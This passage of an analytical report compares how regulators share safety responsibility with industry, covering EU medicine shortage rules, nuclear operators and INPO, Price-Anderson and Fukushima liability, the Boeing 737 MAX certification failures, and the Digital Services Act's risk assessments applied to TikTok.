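Patients can also be harmed when a drug is unavailable. The European Parliament's *Critical medicines* attributes more than half of reported shortages in the EU to manufacturing problems. Many of the drugs are old and cheap, so the company loses little when production stops, but hospitals have to ration or postpone treatment. In September 2024, a hurricane flooded a North Carolina factory that made about 60 percent of the intravenous fluids used in American hospitals.

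American manufacturers of important drugs must warn the FDA six months before they stop or interrupt production, or as soon as they can if the problem is sudden. They must also keep plans for managing supply risks. But the FDA cannot fine a company for failing to give notice and can only publish a letter naming it.

The EU will soon go further. Parliament gave final approval to its pharmaceutical reform on November 25, 2026, and the new regulation and directive will enter into force on December 23, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). Most provisions will apply from December 2028. The measures against shortages start earlier, but sources disagree on when. Europa Press lists compulsory prevention plans among the rules that apply from December 23, whereas GMP Insiders' *EMA Revises the Shortage Prevention Plan Risk Assessment Ahead of the Mid-2027* gives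 a legal deadline in mid-2027.

The law firm CMS describes companies' duties in *Avoiding supply shortages under the EU pharma package*, based on the text that negotiators agreed before the final votes. A company must give twelve months' notice before it permanently stops selling a drug in a country, and six months' notice of a temporary interruption. It also needs a plan for every prescription drug, in which it maps its factories and suppliers, rates the risks and explains how it will control them. The Commission can fine a company up to 5 percent of its EU turnover for breaches involving drugs authorised at EU level. In its *Guidance for industry on implementing Shortage Prevention Plans (SPP)* (2026), EMA asks for more detail where a shortage would be more dangerous, which should spare companies some work on drugs that are easy to replace.

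The Austrian industry association Pharmig complained in APA-OTS's *EU-Arzneimittelreform* (2026) that the reform's extra duties make investment in Europe less attractive. An industry lobby can be expected to object to new duties, but the complaint deserves some attention for cheap drugs, because a manufacturer with thin profits may respond to extra costs by leaving the market, as vaccine makers once did. The reform partly addresses this risk. Before a company permanently withdraws a critical medicine, it must publicly offer to transfer its authorisation or give access to its data so that another firm can take over production.

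Plans that look sound individually can also fail together. Ten companies might each name the same factory as their alternative source of an ingredient, and that factory might be unable to supply them all at once. The reform makes EU and national authorities responsible for looking for such dependencies in the supply of critical medicines. They can require any company to hand over its plan within two days, but they will find the overlap only if they collect all ten plans and compare them.

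## Nuclear operators' duty and the industry's shared liability

A nuclear plant, like a new drug, needs official approval before use, and the company must supply the evidence that it is safe. Article 9 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires member countries to ensure that "prime responsibility for the safety of a nuclear installation" rests with the licence holder. Under the safety principles of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), designers, builders and contractors have their own duties, but the licence holder cannot delegate its responsibility to them.

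The operator analyses how its plant could fail and updates the analysis throughout the plant's life. The government regulator reviews that analysis, issues the licence, inspects the plant and can suspend or revoke the licence. It also sets or approves the safety requirements, so the operator doesn't decide how much risk is acceptable.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published safety goals in 1986. Under these goals, the risk that a reactor accident will promptly kill someone living nearby should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk of dying in other accidents. Other accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal was 5 in 10 million a year. The NRC also uses a benchmark that is easier to apply, under which a reactor's chance of serious core damage should not exceed 1 in 10,000 per year. With 94 reactors at that limit, there would be about one such accident a century.

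The rule on prime responsibility makes it harder for an operator to avoid responsibility by citing its regulator's approval. Nasdaq argued in court that its supervisor had accepted its membership rules. A reactor operator that made a similar argument would still be responsible for safety, because its own staff run the plant every day and inspectors see only part of what they do.

### How operators came to inspect each other

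In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island's operators.

That December, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) recounts that one chief executive told the others that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Because electricity can come from other sources, an accident at one nuclear plant might lead the public to demand that they all close.

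INPO's teams examine the staff's knowledge, the equipment, the procedures and the management, and give each plant a grade from 1 to 5. Once a year INPO's president showed the grades to a gathering of chief executives, starting with the best. One executive called this "management by embarrassment". By 2010 INPO had carried out more than 1,200 reviews, or over 16 per plant.

At first INPO sent its reports to the whole industry, but the inspectors softened their language because chief executives worried about bad publicity. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, INPO's chief executive at the time of the study, said that discussions became more candid. But because the reports are restricted, outsiders cannot check INPO's judgments.

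Insurance puts some financial pressure on operators. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required them to insure against the cost of stabilising and cleaning up their own sites, now for at least $1.06 billion per site. The only insurer that offers this cover is a mutual company owned by the utilities, which considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. This resembles the compulsory insurance in Shavell's model, except that the policy covers the operator's own cleanup costs, not harm to the public.

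INPO can get managers removed, although it cannot close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, several reviews found serious problems that the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix. INPO's president wrote to the chief executive, and an industry panel then criticised the company's leadership so harshly that the board made top managers retire early. The new managers carried out INPO's recommendations, and the plant improved. The state also helped INPO. The NRC had ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the company could not restart it without satisfying the regulator.

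### Whether INPO made reactors safer

Taylor and Wolak point to several improvements. American reactors produced less than 50 percent of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91 percent in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them. INPO's index of performance and safety nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004.

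It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC tightened its own oversight after the accident, experienced companies took over plants from smaller ones, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for running their reactors more of the time. INPO's index also includes output, which measures reliability more than safety. The pattern in shutdowns is stronger evidence of INPO's effect, since INPO put the most pressure on the worst plants, but plants with unusually bad records would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

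The absence of another meltdown is only weak evidence that the risk is low. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. If the yearly chance of a meltdown were 1 in 4,500 per reactor, more than twice the NRC's benchmark for core damage, there would still be a 37 percent chance of no meltdown in that time. A near miss occurred in 2002, again at Davis-Besse, where leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a liner less than a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. INPO's reviews had not caught the problem, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks.

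INPO probably helped, because it spread lessons between plants and gave chief executives a personal reason to care about them. The evidence does not show that it could replace a regulator.

### Why banks have no equivalent

Taylor and Wolak recommended studying whether finance could use an INPO of its own, but listed differences that make the idea hard to copy. Banks compete and guard their methods, whereas many utilities had local monopolies and could share what they knew. A bank's risks are also harder for outsiders to monitor than a nuclear plant's. Regulators fixed the price of much nuclear electricity, so an owner gained little by taking risks, while a bank can earn a great deal from a risky strategy before it fails.

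The most important difference from banking is that a government can phase out the whole nuclear industry after a disaster, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident. Banks do pay for each other's failures, as they did after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but no government will close the whole banking system.

Participants in a Hoover Institution seminar, where Ellis explained INPO's methods, came to similar conclusions. They thought a shared body might still help with stress tests by keeping a common collection of models. This is more realistic than peer inspection because a bank would not have to reveal its trading strategy to competitors.

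The conditions that helped INPO have also weakened. Many owners now sell their reactors' power in wholesale markets, where a jump in prices might lead them to delay a shutdown that safety required. Taylor and Wolak put a reactor's operating cost at about $15 per megawatt-hour and the usual price at $50 to $60, but prices in Texas reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn about $3 million an hour above its operating costs, compared with around $40,000 normally.

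### What every reactor owes after an accident

The law also requires the utilities to share the cost of an accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much operators can owe the public, to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* give the current amounts.

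| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | Insurers, funded by the operator's premiums | $500 million |
| Up to $158.026 million for each of 95 reactors | All reactor owners | $15.01 billion |
| A surcharge of up to 5 percent of that payment | All reactor owners | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | $16.26 billion |

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm to the public and the insurers pay the first $500 million. Dividing the other $9.5 billion among 95 reactors gives $100 million each, so a company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion even if the accident happened at another company's plant. The money would arrive slowly, because companies don't have to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor for one accident. That limits the yearly total for all 95 reactors to $2.35 billion, and collecting the full $158 million for each would take until the seventh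 year.

Operators must show every year that they could pay, for instance with a letter of credit or proof of sufficient cash flow. If an operator still fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf, claim its property as security and suspend its licence. These powers would make it difficult for owners to take money out of the company before it has to pay, as the Sacklers did at Purdue.

If the harm exceeds the total, Congress has committed to consider further relief, but the law does not guarantee any particular amount. No accident has reached the second layer. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, including legal costs.

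The scheme itself gives an operator little reason to take care. In the example, the owner of the damaged reactor contributes the same $100 million as everyone else, whereas a clearing house uses up the defaulter's own money first. The risk of losing an expensive reactor is probably the greater deterrent. Sharing the cost also gives the other owners a reason to watch the least careful operator, and INPO gives them a way to do so.

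### Is the cap a subsidy?

According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), critics call Price-Anderson an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets, while supporters say it provides an assured source of compensation, which victims might get later or not at all through ordinary lawsuits. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that the government has relieved the industry of other costly responsibilities, including high-level radioactive waste.

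The critics are right that the cap is a subsidy, since an operator pays nothing for the expected harm above it. Its size depends on how likely a very bad accident is. The damage outside the plant at Fukushima is likely to cost about $100 billion, $84 billion more than the American scheme provides. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year, the subsidy would be worth about $840,000 per reactor a year, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be worth $8.4 million. Published estimates vary even more widely. The economists Dubin and Rothwell calculated about $22 million per reactor in 1990, and the Congressional Budget Office about $600,000 in 2008. A large reactor sells around $400 million of electricity a year, so on most of these figures the subsidy is not what keeps existing plants in business.

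The supporters' reply is a good argument for the shared pool, which can raise more than many operators could pay alone, but it does not justify the cap. Congress could keep the pool and still hold the operator responsible for any damages beyond it, so that victims could claim whatever assets the company had left.

### Unlimited liability at Fukushima

Japanese law made operators strictly liable for all nuclear damage, with no cap, but required them to have only ¥120 billion of insurance or other cover per site. It excused an operator from liability if an exceptionally grave natural disaster caused the damage.

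On March 11, 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The flood cut the power for cooling, and three reactor cores melted. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The government declined to apply the natural-disaster exception to operator liability, so TEPCO was liable for all the damage.

In 2023 the government estimated the total cost at ¥23.4 trillion, or roughly $156 billion.

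| Cost | ¥ trillion | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 9.2 | TEPCO and other nuclear operators, over decades |
| Dismantling the reactors | 8.0 | TEPCO |
| Removing contamination from land | 4.0 | Planned profits from the state's TEPCO shares |
| Storing contaminated soil | 2.2 | The state |

A year before the accident, TEPCO had net assets of about ¥2.5 trillion, around a ninth of the accident's total cost, so it could not pay what it owed. To keep it from going bankrupt, the state created a fund that advances it money without interest. TEPCO and the other nuclear operators repay the fund through yearly contributions, part of which electricity customers cover in their bills. Japan therefore has a shared pool similar to the American one, but created it only after the accident. The state also bought a controlling stake in TEPCO for ¥1 trillion in 2012, and would have to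 sell those shares for about ¥5 trillion to cover the cost of decontamination.

TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their investment, but its banks and bondholders did not have to take losses. Lenders who expect a nuclear operator to be rescued have less reason to care about its safety, as do lenders to a bank that they expect to be rescued.

The courts then had to decide whether anybody besides TEPCO was at fault. In 2008 TEPCO's staff had calculated, from an official earthquake forecast, that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Managers asked for further study instead of building defences. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled by three votes to one that the state did not owe evacuees damages for failing to order TEPCO to protect the plant. The majority reasoned that a sea wall based on the forecast would not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different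 direction. The dissenting judge thought the state could also have made TEPCO waterproof its buildings. This seems the better view, since a regulator need not rely on a wall alone.

A month later, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion, a sum they could never have paid, in a case brought by shareholders. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025, finding that the forecast had not been reliable enough to oblige the executives to stop the reactors, and the shareholders appealed. In March 2025 the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal charges.

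So strict liability worked well for victims, who might have received much less under a negligence rule. But unlimited liability did little to deter, because TEPCO could not pay and its executives ended up owing nothing.

The regulator had failed too. It belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although Article 8 of the Convention requires countries to keep regulation effectively separate from promotion. Japan set up an independent regulator in 2012.

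### The American licensing overhaul

The regulator's independence is now in dispute in the United States. On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations. Proposals were due in nine months and final rules in eighteen, according to the agency's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The order also made it official policy to quadruple the country's nuclear fleet by 2050. In a 2024 law, Congress had already told the NRC to speed up licensing.

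Several of the changes mainly affect how quickly the NRC works. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes an October rule that lets companies reuse test data from reactors built for the Energy Department or the military. This is sensible because it avoids repeating good tests. Companies must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their own reactor differs.

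The NRC also finalised faster hearings for people who challenge a licence. It aims to finish most cases in about a year, partly by starting before its staff have completed their technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Starting early saves months, but opponents may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's conclusions. In November the NRC announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on novel designs and other important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee has little to add when a familiar design is licensed again, so the effect of this change on safety depends heavily on who decides which designs are novel.

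Other proposals affect safety more directly. *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026) describes a 339-page draft that would reduce reporting of non-emergency events, change earthquake requirements and allow more flexible staffing in control rooms. Fewer reports would save work, but the operators at Three Mile Island lacked this kind of information about a minor event elsewhere.

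The NRC's most controversial proposal would replace a radiation standard known as ALARA, for "as low as reasonably achievable", with fixed requirements. Under ALARA, operators have to keep people's exposure as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can. A consultant quoted by Fortune (2026) said that ALARA had created a "moving target". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, warned that the change could raise permissible doses in some cases, though they would stay below the legal limit. For the public that limit is 100 millirem a year, about a third of what an average American receives from natural sources.

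The disagreement is about whether very small doses do any harm. ALARA makes sense if every dose adds a little risk, as the IAEA's standards assume, because each reduction then helps someone. Trump's order directed the NRC to reconsider that assumption on the grounds that it lacked a sound scientific basis. Harm from such small doses would be too rare to detect reliably, so researchers are unlikely to settle the question soon. Fixed limits could also conflict with Article 15 of the Convention, which the United States has ratified and which requires countries to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. They could comply only if the NRC set them low enough.

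Critics worry at least as much about who controls the regulator. Trump fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, which Democrats called illegal (Portuondo 2025, *NRC nominee vows to promote safety, independence*). Two other commissioners warned that they could be fired over safety decisions (E&E News, *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*), and one of them said that staff cuts would make it extremely difficult to meet the deadlines while maintaining safety standards. Ho Nieh, who now chairs the NRC, told Congress in April 2026 that the agency was not under attack (Portuondo 2026, *‘Not under attack’*). He also argued that quick decisions and a strong focus on safety go together. They can if the agency has enough experts, but its 2027 budget request includes 7 percent fewer staff (American Nuclear Society, *NRC commissioners testify before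 U.S. House subcommittee*).

A commissioner who can be fired for refusing a licence is less independent, even if nobody threatens to fire them. This matters more in nuclear power than in many industries because operators do not pay for the worst accidents, so the public relies heavily on the regulator to prevent them.

In November 2026 the NRC allowed Long Mott Energy to build four small reactors beside a chemical plant in Texas. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors* that the reactors would lack a containment, the strong, sealed structure that kept most of the radiation inside at Three Mile Island. The design relies instead on ceramic-coated fuel particles, which are meant to hold in radioactive material even at very high temperatures. The company still needs a separate licence to operate the reactors, so the NRC can demand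 further evidence about the fuel before they start up.

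## Aircraft makers that certify part of their own designs

An airliner, like a reactor or a drug, needs government approval before anyone may use it. The FDA's own staff analyse a drug company's data, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets an aircraft manufacturer's employees give much of the approval on the FAA's behalf.

A new design needs a type certificate from the FAA. The FAA and the manufacturer agree which safety rules apply, and the manufacturer plans and carries out the analyses and flight tests. Someone must then examine the results and make a "finding of compliance" with each rule. Once the findings are complete, the FAA issues the certificate. The factory and each plane it builds need separate approvals. A manufacturer that modifies an old design can apply for an amended certificate, and generally has to show compliance only for the parts the change affects. Boeing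 obtained certification for the 737 MAX this way in 2017, as a descendant of a plane from 1967.

### A target of one in a billion

Under FAA guidance, any failure that could destroy the plane should have a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators based this figure on a rough calculation. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in onboard systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that a plane could suffer about a hundred different catastrophic failures and divided the one-in-10-million risk equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

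Less serious failures are allowed to happen more often. The last column applies the limits to a hypothetical fleet of 5,000 planes that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Cases a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the plane | 1 in 1 billion | 0.015, or one in 67 years |
| Hazardous | Serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 |
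| Major | Much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 150 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 |

The state sets the acceptable level of risk, but the manufacturer proposes the severity class for each failure. If the manufacturer chooses one class too low, the rules allow the failure to happen a hundred times as often.

### Employees who sign for the regulator

American law allows the FAA to delegate inspections, tests and findings to qualified private individuals. About 1,500 people work in the Boeing unit that holds this authority. Boeing pays them, but they represent the FAA when they make a finding. Some AI companies now have the reverse arrangement, with outside assessors working inside the company. Under an older system, the FAA individually appointed the engineers who made findings and dealt with them directly, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed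 them.

The FAA delegates certification work because it lacks the staff and some of the expertise to do it all itself. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that most other aviation authorities also delegate. It found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers.

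### How the 737 MAX's software passed

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

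Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice and correct an unwanted activation. FAA guidance suggested that they would respond within four seconds. On this assumption Boeing rated the malfunction "hazardous" in unusual flight conditions and only "major" in normal flight, a rating that would have allowed a fleet like the one above 150 cases a year. Boeing also assumed that a plane would be in those unusual conditions only a thousandth of the time. The system could therefore malfunction once in 10,000 hours and still meet the hazardous limit of once in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this was not a standard way to show compliance. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out the design, because under FAA guidance the failure of a single part must not be able to bring down a plane.

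Boeing had evidence against its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this. It found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules did not require them to.

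Boeing also had a financial reason to play down the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching to the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing approved the plan.

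In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail surface up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. Boeing did not redo its safety analysis. The chief project engineer who approved the redesign later said he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

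The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS's safety documents for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That seems likely if the FAA had received the simulator result. Without that result, FAA reviewers would have had to question an assumption that the agency's own guidance supported.

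### The two crashes

In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to switch off the power to the tail surface, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, the same malfunction brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX six minutes after takeoff, killing 157.

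After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the EU and Canada had done so, and lifted the ban in November 2020. In its own review, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues. The new software compares readings from both sensors and activates only once per event.

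The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion. In 2021 it also agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal fraud charge, including $500 million for the victims' families. Unlike Purdue or TEPCO, Boeing could pay. But liability deters a company only if its managers expect the harm, and those who approved MCAS thought pilots could handle a malfunction.

### The 2020 reform and safety management systems

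In December 2020 Congress passed requirements that correspond closely to the failures in the MAX case. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must approve each new company employee who will represent it, and companies may not interfere with these employees' work. The agency must also check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical or novel features.

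The law also required the FAA to make manufacturers run a safety management system. The agency did so in a 2024 rule, which gave existing manufacturers about three years to comply. Under this management-based duty, a company must look for hazards, rate them, reduce them and check that its remedies work. It must also name an executive who is accountable for the system and give employees a confidential way to report dangers.

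*Lessons from the financial 'accident'* (Sparrow, 2009) argues that a very safe industry has to look for early signs of trouble, because once investigators have removed the known causes of crashes, the next crash will probably have a cause that nobody has seen before. Sparrow, a Harvard professor of public management, also warns regulators against relying on industry experts to imagine the worst. A manufacturer's safety system is therefore a poor substitute for the FAA's own review of a new design.

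### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after takeoff, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that Boeing's workers had opened the panel in the factory so that others could repair some rivets. They closed it without the four bolts meant to hold it in place and made no record of the work. The board blamed Boeing's poor training, guidance and oversight, and said that the FAA's inspections and audits had failed to deal with a recurring problem.

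Boeing already had a voluntary safety management system, which the board found inadequate. The FAA had issued that plane's airworthiness certificate itself, because in 2019 it had taken this job away from Boeing for every MAX. But an inspector at the end of the production line could hardly have seen missing bolts behind a cabin wall, so the FAA's certification of the finished plane did not make up for weak control of the work inside the factory.

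### What Boeing has regained

The FAA has now handed final checks back to Boeing. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 in alternate weeks. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA let Boeing issue them all in July 2026, after finding that its own inspectors and Boeing's had reported similar production problems. This was a fairly good test, because both sets of inspectors were checking planes from the same factories. But Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison, and it covered only the final checks.

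Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that government inspectors will now focus more on defects earlier in production, where the door-plug error occurred. The FAA has also raised its limit on MAX production from 38 planes a month to 47. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) report in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that the FAA still has to complete an audit before Boeing can deliver planes from a new 737 assembly line.

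How much of a design Boeing may approve remains unsettled. The company never entirely lost its authority to approve parts of its own designs, and in 2025 the FAA renewed that authority for three years. The agency now examines new designs more closely, which is one reason the latest versions of the MAX are years late. The FAA approved the largest, the MAX 10, on October 20, 2026. Boeing had planned to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2023 and now expects to deliver it in 2027, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). On December 4, the first MAX 7, the smallest version, was days from delivery (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest*).

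Foreign regulators provide another check. Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) report in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* that Canada's regulator must give its own approval before WestJet can receive its first MAX 10, and that it expects to do so within weeks.

### Was delegation the problem?

Critics of delegation can point to the divided loyalties of the employees involved. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who represented the FAA, 39 percent of respondents said they had faced "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The 2020 reform has not ended such pressure. In 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included pressing one of these employees to sign off a MAX that did not meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

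Others blame the regulator's weakness. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself make planes less safe if the regulator is properly involved. The FAA had two technical staff for each Boeing programme, which was too few for proper involvement. It also lacked independence. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described how FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts, for example over protecting the 787 from lightning. Ending delegation would not have helped in that case, because FAA employees had done the review and their managers overruled them.

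Aviation's safety record supports this second view, up to a point. In the years before the panel's 2019 report, there was about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. That run ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided and 67 people died, but the airliner's design was not to blame. The FAA has delegated for decades, so delegation is clearly compatible with very safe flying. The record is weaker evidence about the arrangement in which Boeing chose the FAA's representatives. The FAA has grounded two of the jets it certified after that arrangement began in 2009, first the 787, because of battery fires, and then the MAX.

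The regulator's weakness is a better explanation than delegation, but delegation can add to that weakness. FAA engineers who do not work on a system may lose the knowledge they need to question the manufacturer, and the review found signs of this with MCAS. The FAA can safely delegate routine findings about familiar parts, but it should make the findings itself for new systems that could crash a plane, even if that means hiring more engineers.

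Aviation owes part of its safety record to learning about mistakes before they kill anyone. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake, but only that airline's pilots heard about it. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others and removed their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally does not penalise someone who promptly reports an accidental violation. NASA has received more than two million reports, and many industries could copy the scheme. But pilots could not have warned anyone about MCAS before the first crash, because the people who knew enough to do so worked for Boeing, which had not told pilots the system existed.

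## Online platforms that assess their own risks to society

Online platforms do not need a regulator's approval to change the algorithms that select what millions of people see. The 737 MAX, by contrast, needed FAA certification before airlines could fly it, even though Boeing's own employees had approved much of its design. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) leaves platforms free to change their algorithms without prior approval, but it requires the largest services to study the harm they may do to society, reduce it and pay an outside auditor to check their work.

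### What the Act requires

These duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates each service. Counting users is much easier than weighing the ten factors the American Council had to consider for MetLife, but cruder. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* cites Silicon Valley Bank as a warning that size alone is a poor measure of systemic risk.

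The Act lists four groups of systemic risk.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Illegal content | Fraudulent advertisements, unsafe toys |
| Harm to fundamental rights | Discrimination, less varied news media |
| Harm to public debate, elections and public security | False claims about how to vote |
| Gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors or people's well-being | An endless stream of videos about extreme dieting |

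Each company must assess these risks every year and before it adds a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. It has to examine the design of its service, including its advertising and its recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees). It must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. The company chooses the measures, though the Act suggests some, such as changing an algorithm or checking users' ages. This is a management-based duty, like the duty of aircraft makers to run safety management systems.

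An auditor examines the company's compliance at least once a year, at the company's expense. The European Union's audit rules call for a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence that the audit has not missed errors or omissions. The company later publishes its assessment and the audit report, though it may remove confidential parts. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers have a right to the service's publicly visible data.

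The designated companies pay a yearly fee towards the Commission's supervision, capped at 0.05 percent of their worldwide net profit, so a company that earned €10 billion would pay at most €5 million. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaching the Act, and the fines go to the EU budget. Users can sue for compensation, but they would have to prove that the breach caused their loss. Proving that a breach caused a teenager's depression could be as hard as proving that Vioxx caused a particular heart attack.

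### TikTok's feed and young users

TikTok's "For You" feed shows each user a continuous stream of videos. The more a user watches one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. One video about dieting may be harmless, but hundreds in a row can damage a young person's mental health.

TikTok identified some of these dangers in its own risk assessments. Its safeguards include mixing other subjects into the feed, letting users refresh it, and offering a "not interested" button. The Act requires an auditor to judge whether the analysis and the safeguards are good enough. Auditors have no agreed standard for how many sad videos in a row are too many, which makes this judgment harder than auditing a company's accounts.

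On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly analysed its risks or set adequate safeguards. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes the investigation. Officials obtained internal documents and studied about 20,000 videos, with help from mental health professionals and system design specialists. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They concluded that TikTok's mixing of videos was ineffective, that refreshing helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want to see instead of how long they watch.

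TikTok rejected the Commission's findings as fundamentally false and said they misrepresented how its platform works, according to Li (2026) in the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*. The company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The Commission keeps its exact testing methods secret so that platforms cannot tailor their systems to the tests, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the Commission or TikTok is right. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, has moved toward disclosing the methods behind its stress tests.

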